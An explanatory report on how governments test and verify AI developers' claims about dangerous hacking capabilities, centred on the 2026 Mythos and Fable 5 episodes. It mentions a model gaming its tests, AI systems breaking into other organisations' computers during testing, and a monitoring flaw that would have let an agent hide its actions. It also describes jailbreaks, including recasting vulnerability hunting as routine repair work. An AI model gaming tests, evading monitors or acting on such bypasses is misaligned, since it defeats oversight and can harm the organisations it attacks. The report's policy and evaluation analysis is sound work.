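# How governments can investigate and verify claims about dangerous AI capabilities before acting on them

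## What governments are asked to believe, and who can check it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as developers, sometimes announce that a new system can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks without human help. A government has to find out whether such a claim is true before it restricts a product, warns the public or spends money on defence. This is hard because the developer usually controls the system and its test records, and employs most of the people who understand it. Verification here means getting evidence that does not rest on the developer's word alone. Most of the known cases concern hacking. In one from April 2026, one government issued a warning based on a briefing, while another tested the system first.

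### The announcement and the reaction, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", which are flaws that an intruder can use. The company gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their own systems first.

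The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several of the largest American banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the meeting, that the two wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. On 10 April, three days after the warning, Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out".

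By the 7th, officials had heard from the company. An Anthropic official quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) said that it had briefed senior people across the government before any outside release. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, later confirmed the briefings under his own name, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). Varghese (2026), in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*, relayed a CNBC story that Bessent and Vice President JD Vance had questioned the heads of AI and security companies on a call a week before the announcement. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* traced part of Bessent's worry to threats against American payment systems.

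A briefing from the developer, however detailed, is still the developer's claim. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, complained in Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* that the meeting left no written record and that the factual basis of the briefing behind it "remains undocumented". US officials may have had more than that. A week after the meeting Politico reported that a testing centre in the US Commerce Department was "actively testing" the model's hacking ability, though Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) could not immediately confirm it, and the public record does not show whether those tests had begun by 7 April. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House. A Trump adviser quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that one purpose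 was to sort out, in coarser words, what was nonsense. (The adviser may have had the wider quarrel between the company and the administration in mind as well as the model.)

The British government published its evidence before ministers cited it. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) released test results on 13 April (MLex, *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*, 2026). In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI called the model a step up and the first to complete one of its simulated network attacks from start to finish, but said it was not sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Two days later, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) cited those tests as their reason for writing *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders. They repeated the finding but left out the caveat about well-defended systems.

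The contrast between London and Washington is real but easy to exaggerate. Bloomberg reported on 10 April, before AISI had published anything, that the Bank of England would meet bank and insurance executives about Mythos. A warning also needs less proof than a ban, partly because asking a bank to check its defences does little harm if the claim turns out to be wrong.

### What testers actually test

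A model is a large mathematical function, fitted to vast amounts of text and computer code, that takes in text and produces more text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and both prices and test budgets are set in tokens. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated networks, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at those prices, before any discount. Performance was still rising when the budget ran out, so what a model can do depends partly on how much the user is willing to spend.

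On its own, a model only produces text. To attack a computer, it needs a harness (some developers call it a scaffold), which is software that lets it run programs, see the results, keep notes and try again. A model that uses a harness to pursue a goal over many steps is called an agent. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup Anthropic's researchers used. They put each program under test in a sealed environment without internet access and asked the agent, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The agent read the code, formed a guess, ran the program to test it, and wrote a report. The researchers ran many copies in parallel, each starting from a different file, with the most promising files first, and then had a final agent discard reports of trivial bugs. These techniques are ordinary, but typing the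 same request into a chat window would not test the same thing.

Most of the public uses AI models with safeguards in place. These include training that makes the model refuse certain requests, filters that block dangerous inputs or outputs, and monitoring of accounts for signs of misuse. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets past these safeguards. Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to see how it fails. Testers may ask the developer for a version with the safeguards switched off to measure the model's underlying ability, but they need the safeguards on to test whether the public is protected.

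Testers measure hacking ability mainly with two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of text, which proves that it got in. Each task tests one skill mostly in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the attacker must chain many steps together. One of AISI's ranges has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

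### Four kinds of claim

"Too dangerous to release" sounds like one claim. It usually bundles several, and each calls for its own evidence.

The simplest kind of claim is a capability claim, that a model can do a certain thing. To check it, somebody has to run the model under stated conditions on tasks of known difficulty, preferably alongside older models. A success shows that the model can do the thing under those conditions, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a larger token budget or a better harness might have changed the result.

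Claims about safeguards have the opposite asymmetry, because one working jailbreak refutes the claim that a model will not help with hacking, while a thousand failed attempts only make the claim more believable. Anthropic moved from one kind of claim to the other within a few months. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Even if AISI's April results are sound, they are not evidence of whether the June safeguards work. By the end of June, Fable 5 and its restricted sibling Mythos 5 were at the centre of what Fortune (2026) called a showdown between Anthropic and the Trump administration.

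Some claims concern what a model has already found or produced. An inspector can examine the output itself and may not need the model. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved open problems in mathematics, it supplied machine-checkable proofs that anyone could download and verify in minutes. Claims about software flaws take longer to check, because publishing a flaw before it is repaired would help attackers. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put its partners' total above 10,000. But Carlini and colleagues conceded that the secrecy made some of their claims "difficult to verify". A confirmed discovery is also good evidence of capability because, as they argue, a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about.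 It is weaker evidence of how reliably the model can make such discoveries, or of how much human help and how many failed attempts were involved.

The last kind of claim is about what a model did in a real incident. The evidence is logs, network records and the accounts of the people involved. Re-running the model can show that an attack could have happened as described, but not that it did. According to disclosures in the summer of 2026, systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each broken into other organisations' computers during testing. Taylor notes that Hugging Face, the AI hosting company that OpenAI's system broke into, had detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, so for those five days Hugging Face knew about the break-in but didn't have OpenAI's explanation of it.

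The April announcement combined three of these. Anthropic offered the flaws that Mythos Preview had found as evidence of what it could do, and gave the lack of adequate safeguards as its reason for holding the model back. An official could reasonably have accepted that the flaws were real based on a few repaired bugs, and still have had no independent grounds for accepting the claims about the model's capabilities and safeguards.

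### Who gains from which answer

Developers have reasons to exaggerate danger. Describing a model as too powerful to sell freely helps advertise it, and Anthropic planned to charge the organisations on its access list once their free credits ran out. Critics immediately alleged hype and "fear-based marketing", according to *That Mythos Moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and drew comparisons to 2019, when OpenAI described its GPT-2 model as too dangerous to release. A dangerous product also gives its maker a say when governments write the rules. Anthropic was also fighting in court the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and having a model that federal agencies badly wanted could only help the company. The timing proves nothing about motive, though, because a company with a truly dangerous model would also have gone to the government.

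Restricted access can also have more mundane causes. The Wall Street Journal reported that the US government opposed giving Mythos to more companies because computing power was short. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "Compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

Other pressures push developers to understate what their models can do. Fortune reported in June that OpenAI, at the administration's request, would first offer its new GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had approved. Developers that saw this happen know that an alarming test result can delay sales, which gives them some reason not to look too hard for one. Liability also gives them a reason to understate. Shah argues that a bank that received the Treasury's warning could find it harder to defend weak security in court, because it knew of the danger.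 The same reasoning seems to apply to a developer whose own files describe what its model can do.

A developer may benefit from exaggerating a model's capabilities while withholding it, but once it wants to release the model, it benefits from exaggerating the safeguards. Exaggerating the safeguards is probably more dangerous for the public, because an error there makes an inadequately protected model available to everyone.

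The people who dispute such claims also have interests at stake. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama" and said that smaller or cheaper models could do much the same. He now runs a company built on a different approach to AI. Security firms sell more when customers are afraid, and several were launch partners in Anthropic's project. Ministers like to see their own institutions vindicated, and Kendall and Jarvis used part of their letter to praise AISI as the most advanced capability of its kind in any government. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist with less obviously at stake, was more moderate. The Record reported his view that early claims risked overstating the immediate threat, as similar warnings had accompanied earlier tools. None of these interests shows that anyone was wrong. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in making its claims, and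 AISI's tests still supported much of what it said.

### Who can check

AISI, a research body in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, so it can compare a new model with its predecessors. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI by October 2026), which Politico described as testing Mythos. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements to review models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence service that breaks into foreign networks and protects the government's most sensitive ones, can judge a model against its own hackers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission,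 supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

Having such bodies does not ensure that the agencies that need a model can use it. Two weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps banks and power plants defend themselves, had no access to it. CISA had received a briefing, and had lost more than a third of its staff. By July it was using Mythos to look for bugs in government code, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). Such use teaches an agency a good deal about what the model can find, but it is a poor substitute for a controlled test because nobody knows in advance how many bugs the code contains.

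Jake Taylor, who helped set up the American testing effort in 2023 and now runs an AI company, uses the term "verification asymmetry" for the general problem that AI systems improve quickly while the capacity to check them does not. He says the original team needed to work inside and alongside the leading developers but had neither the funding nor the access to do so. In August 2026 he wrote that this gap had still not closed.

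## Turning a claim into a question that can be tested

The claim "this model can autonomously hack companies" is too vague to test. Its developer could call it true because the model broke into one neglected web server on its five-hundredth attempt, while a critic could call it false because the same model then failed against a bank. Officials therefore first have to rewrite the claim until they and the developer agree on which result would prove it wrong. This requires answers from the people making the claim, but not access to the model. In June 2026 the US government issued an order that took two Anthropic models offline without publicly stating a testable question, and weeks later people were still arguing about exactly what the government had believed.

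### Eight blanks to fill in

A usable version of the claim states:

1. The system and its version, including the harness and whether the safeguards are on. Two products can share one underlying model and still behave very differently.
2. The task. "Hack" can mean finding a flaw, writing an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in), or moving from one machine through a whole network and stealing data.
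3. The target, which might be old code with known flaws, a simulated network, or a live company whose security staff are watching.
4. The human help allowed. Somebody may choose the target, supply a first password, throw out bad ideas or turn the model's output into a working program.
5. The budget in tokens, hours and number of attempts.
6. The success rate.
7. What existing tools already achieve on the same task.
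8. The result that would refute the claim.

With invented numbers, except for the 32 steps and the token budget, which come from AISI's April tests, the vague sentence might become:

> Model X, with its safeguards off and a standard harness, starts with an ordinary employee's login on a 32-step simulated company network that has no active defenders. After one written instruction and no further human help, it completes all 32 steps in at least 30% of attempts, using at most 100 million tokens per attempt. Under the same conditions, the best publicly available model completes all 32 steps in fewer than 5% of attempts.

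This version of the claim can fail in two ways. If the testers run Model X ten times and it never finishes, they have strong evidence against the claim, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would fail ten times in a row less than 3% of the time. Two successes would be much weaker evidence against it, since such a model would do that badly or worse about 38% of the time. The testers therefore have to decide in advance how many attempts to make and what they will count as failure. The claim also fails if the public model does just as well. Model X would then have the ability, but the ability would not be new, and restricting Model X would do little to hinder an attacker.

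The developer may object that its claim was about real companies with real defenders. This objection is useful because the developer then has to say what evidence it has about real companies.

Developers have already done some of this work. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of that industry body has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Such frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for more scrutiny or stronger safeguards. An official can ask the developer which threshold it thinks its model has crossed and which test showed this.

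The seventh blank is for a baseline comparison. Testers give the same task to older or freely available models, or to a person with ordinary security software, to see what the new model adds, which people in the field call uplift. The test conditions have to match, because a weaker model will seem more capable than it is if somebody tells it which file contains the flaw, and less capable if it has to work without a harness.

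### Four days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that opens up a wide range of forbidden tasks at once.

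That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to make Fable 5 give help that its safeguards should have blocked. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) said it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests at the White House's request. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon told Anthropic first. Then on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

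On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control law to require a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

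Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by NewsTimes as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited a rule about military-intelligence uses, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not name any such use that the models made possible. Outsiders could not tell whether the government believed that somebody had bypassed one of Fable's safeguards, that the public could now use Mythos's full hacking ability, or that a hostile state already had the model.

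### What Amazon's researchers showed

Amazon has kept its account private. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details. The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who runs Luta Security and whom Anthropic asked to review the research paper. She wrote in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

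By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, a less capable Anthropic model, open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as routine repair work. They then turned its output by hand, in several steps, into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic later disclosed that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

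This finding is modest when set against the eight blanks. The system was Fable 5 with its safeguards on, the targets were samples of code and not working networks, and people did a good deal of the work. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic gave a budget or a success rate. The finding refutes any claim that Fable's safeguards block everything they are meant to, but it falls far short of showing that a member of the public could use Fable to run an attack from start to finish. Kahn (2026) likewise wrote in *Fix this code* that the bypass, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock Mythos's most notable ability, which is to find several flaws and chain them into a whole attack without help.

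Moussouris is well qualified but not neutral. Anthropic picked her, although she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to drop the controls, arguing that several other models could review code for flaws in much the same way. Moussouris says her colleagues who signed had not read the paper. Their signatures are decent evidence about what other models can do, because many of them see those models at work every day, but are not evidence about what Amazon's researchers found.

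### The best case for the order

The next day, White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's version, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails separating the consumer product from Mythos's unrestricted hacking ability. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he declined. Sacks said Anthropic itself had argued that Mythos was dangerous enough to regulate as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call a way of operating that weapon minor.

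Some of the record supports him. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic's own launch documents described a jailbreak that AISI got working on single exchanges within hours of testing and extended to longer agent tasks within days. On its face, this is more worrying than anything in the public accounts of Amazon's paper. AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours in April, but no export order followed. The government may also have had more evidence than Anthropic knew of, given the calls from other companies. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's finding, and the agency concluded that users could remove the guardrails.

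The NSA's conclusion would carry the most weight if it meant that all the guardrails were removed, not only the one that Amazon's researchers had bypassed. Outsiders cannot tell which it meant without the audit. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, also wrote that the agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, so it already favored restrictions when it took up the question.

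In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed them to CAISI, which is elsewhere in the same department. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

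The administration and Anthropic disagree about how the company responded. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quoted a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said Anthropic's first position was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem, and the company said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, but Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about the Fable jailbreak. If that suspicion was the real reason, testing Fable's safeguards would not have addressed it, and officials should have asked for access logs.

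### The comparison that would have changed the question

An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none of them surpassed the bar set by Mythos. By that reasoning, one baseline comparison would have settled most of the technical argument. Officials could have given Amazon's code samples to models below that bar and seen whether they found the same flaws. If they did, Amazon's researchers had got nothing from Fable that they couldn't have got from models already on general sale. The question would then have been whether an attacker gained anything by getting past Fable's safeguards, rather than whether somebody could get past them, since Anthropic had conceded at launch that somebody would.

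Anthropic ran this comparison, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested on the single exploit could reproduce it, even Haiku 4.5, one of the weakest on the list.

Anthropic had a strong interest in that answer, and its post reports the result without the number of attempts, the success rates or the prompts. A reader therefore cannot rule out that Fable found the flaws every time and Haiku once in fifty attempts. But a government could have checked the claim without the developer's cooperation, because anyone with Amazon's paper and a few ordinary accounts could have repeated the test.

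Anthropic did not say how long the work took. On the evening of 12 June, hours after the 90-minute ultimatum, it reported that GPT-5.5 and other public models could do the same, though it had a head start because Amazon had told it about the finding earlier. The full list appeared 18 days later. A government team that received the paper on Thursday night could plausibly have had a rough answer by the weekend. That is a guess based on how small the task was, and it assumes someone was responsible for doing it.

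The comparison would not have shown whether a bypass that gave its first users harmless results could produce worse ones if someone pushed it further. To find out, testers would have to run Fable with the bypass alongside Mythos 5 on much harder tasks, such as AISI's simulated networks, and measure how much of the gap between them the bypass closes. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its post does not describe an attempt to use the technique to expose them. CNAS proposes a standing process for such reports, in which CAISI and the NSA would reproduce the attack and its variants, try it on models from across the industry, and judge how serious it is before anyone decides on a response.

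### The new classifier and the end of the order

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, and by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. A new classifier, a smaller AI system used for filtering, eventually ended the impasse, at least in public. Anthropic trained it on the behaviour in Amazon's report and said it stopped the technique in over 99% of cases, passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

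That figure covers one technique, so it does not mean that Fable resists 99% of jailbreaks, and it is little evidence of how well the classifier would work against somebody who had studied it and tried something else. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, but did not say how many more. Moussouris had written in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's number is right, she was wrong that the behaviour couldn't be fixed, but she looks more right about the effect on defenders. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article that discloses a tie to Amazon's board, reported complaints that Fable had become more restrictive about coding, and in a later post Moussouris herself objected to "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

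CAISI's opinion is known only through Anthropic, which wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as broken. Anthropic's account seems inconsistent with Kessler's reference to CAISI, though they could both be true if CAISI ran its tests after the order.

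On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a limited number of trusted users. In his letter, which Axios quoted, he referred to "significant progress". The Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree to Fable's return. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. According to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments to work with the government and to report malicious activity, and reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. The quoted passages are about cooperation and contain no test result, so another developer could not learn from them what its own model would have to withstand.

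### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic argued that the episode had gone badly because developers and governments had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July, after working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it published a draft scale that rates each jailbreak technique on four axes.

| Axis | What it asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the technique take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences |
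| Breadth | On how many targets and kinds of attack does it work? | A single flaw | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly obvious |

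The four scores add up to a level between CJS-0 (informational) and CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if the sum seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it. If capability gain scores zero, the assessment stops there and the level is CJS-0.

Because of that last rule, the rating depends heavily on the baseline comparison. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the bypass that took two models offline rates CJS-0, even though it would probably score high for discoverability because the technique amounted to an ordinary request. If the tests were wrong and Fable was finding things that other models missed, the rating would rise by more than one level.

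The rating also changes with time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then would have given attackers something new, but a model that finds it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it. This reasoning is sound for deciding whether to withdraw one product, since withdrawing it would not stop anybody. But the scale measures only what a model adds to the tools attackers already have, not how dangerous those tools have become. If freely available models learn to write serious exploits, the same output from Fable will be rated closer to CJS-0 even though it does just as much damage as before.

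CNAS's rival scale has a depth axis, which measures whether a jailbreak works for only a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long-running agent task. Anthropic partly covers this under breadth, reasoning that a broader technique is more likely to work at every step of an attack. But depth deserves its own score, because an attack on a company takes many steps and a jailbreak that stops working after the first answer is of limited use. The draft also has no axis for detection, which is odd because Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch whatever gets past the classifiers and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help it do so. It also leaves out how much a fix would hinder the defenders who use the model.

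The scale also rates only techniques that somebody has already found. A government deciding whether to allow a release needs to estimate how hard it will be to find the next one, for example how many hours a skilled team would need to find a serious jailbreak. AISI's experience with Fable is more informative for that estimate than any score for Amazon's technique.

Who scores a jailbreak matters because outsiders may struggle to check the score. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes the scale as modelled on CVSS, the system security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. Outsiders can often get hold of ordinary software and check a flaw's rating themselves, but an AI developer can change its safeguards overnight, and it holds the records of who used a jailbreak and for what. Anthropic has opened a channel through which anyone can report a cyber jailbreak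 of Fable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* credits the channel with letting researchers warn other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the channel offers no payment and covers only hacking, and according to the same article, most developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

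## Getting access to the model by agreement

Once officials have a question that a test could answer, they need access to the model. So far developers have usually given it voluntarily, so they have also chosen what access to give. An ordinary customer account may be enough to refute a claim about safeguards, but it will not show what the model can do without them or whether the company's staff ignored a warning.

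### What each level of access can show

The lowest level of access is the public interface, where testers use the product as a customer does, through a website or an API (a connection that lets a program send requests to the model). This shows what an ordinary user can do with the product, and it requires nobody's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several assessments of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, made without company involvement. But when a product refuses to hack anything, testers can't tell whether the model is able to. The risks are small, except that the developer can usually read the prompts, which may reveal concerns an intelligence agency wants to keep secret.

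Testing a model with its safeguards off removes most of that ambiguity. For an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received both the final version and a "railfree" one. Running the same tasks on both also shows how much the safeguards limit what the model does. But anyone who steals the tester's login gets a model without safeguards.

Visible reasoning and logs help testers judge whether a result is real. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, known as a chain of thought, but developers often show customers only a summary. The raw text, together with a record of every command the model ran, can reveal that it solved a task by cheating. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had noticed that OpenAI's o3 model tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. Reasoning that shows no cheating is weaker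 evidence, because a model's written steps do not always match what produced its answer. The main risk of sharing the raw reasoning is commercial, since a rival could train its own model on it.

Permission to fine-tune lets testers train the model further on their own examples. They can then check whether a model that fails a task lacks the ability or has only learned to refuse or hold back. This test gives about the best support available for a claim that a model cannot do something, and it shows what a thief could turn a stolen copy into. However, the testers may create a model more dangerous than the one they received. Developers seem to grant this permission rarely, and the list of what OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol does not include it.

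Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A tester who holds a copy can run it on a sealed government machine, hide the prompts from the developer, study what happens inside the model, and be sure that nobody has changed it between tests. The risk is greater than at any other level of access because nobody can recall a stolen copy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. One compromise is for outsiders to work on the developer's premises, as the AI company Goodfire agreed to do in November 2026 when it took on analyzing OpenAI's models during training.

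Access to staff and internal records settles questions that no model test can, such as what the company knew, who used a model, and whether anyone was monitoring it. In the summer of 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher into OpenAI to examine the software that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found a weakness an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions. Testing the model alone could easily have missed this weakness because it was in the monitoring system. Companies fear that outside researchers will pass trade secrets to competitors, so they require confidentiality terms. The researchers with the most access may therefore face the tightest limits on what they can disclose.

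These levels are not strictly cumulative. For example, an evaluator can work in the developer's office and still not know how the model is built.

### The agreements with CAISI and AISI

Voluntary government access to models began in earnest in 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not cover every leading developer.

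On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating American developers to five. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent institute, NIST, reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments, though the announcement does not mention whether developers hand over weights for this. The number of evaluations shows that the access is real and routine, but not how deep any one test went, and "frequently" means that CAISI may sometimes have had to test with the safeguards on.

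OpenAI has described one such collaboration. In July 2025 CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and learned how it was built. The team later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two security flaws, which at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. A tester who stopped there would have reported that the flaws did not matter, but the team combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent itself. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the reports, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

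AISI's work with OpenAI that year concerned biological misuse. According to TMCnet's summary, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes, internal policy documents, model versions with some protections removed, and access to the chain of thought of its monitoring models. They met weekly, and AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. For some of the fixes, OpenAI had to retrain a model. This arrangement is close to ideal for improving safeguards, but less suitable for checking a claim that the developer would rather not see refuted, because the developer decides what the testers get and reports the results to the public. AISI's published results on Mythos are better evidence for an outsider because the institute reported them itself.

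In late 2024, the British and American institutes also jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, comparing it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that the upgraded model completed 90% of the non-expert hacking tasks but only 36% of those at the next level, apprentice. Joint testing lets each institute check the other's methods and saves the developer from answering the same questions twice. The NIST announcement of May 2026 mentions information-sharing but names no foreign partner. A month later, the US government decided to build a classified benchmark, which will probably make it harder for CAISI to compare scores with AISI, even though American and British intelligence agencies routinely exchange secrets.

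### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export-control letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a way for the government to see powerful models early. The agencies had to consult the White House and NIST.

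Their first task was to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

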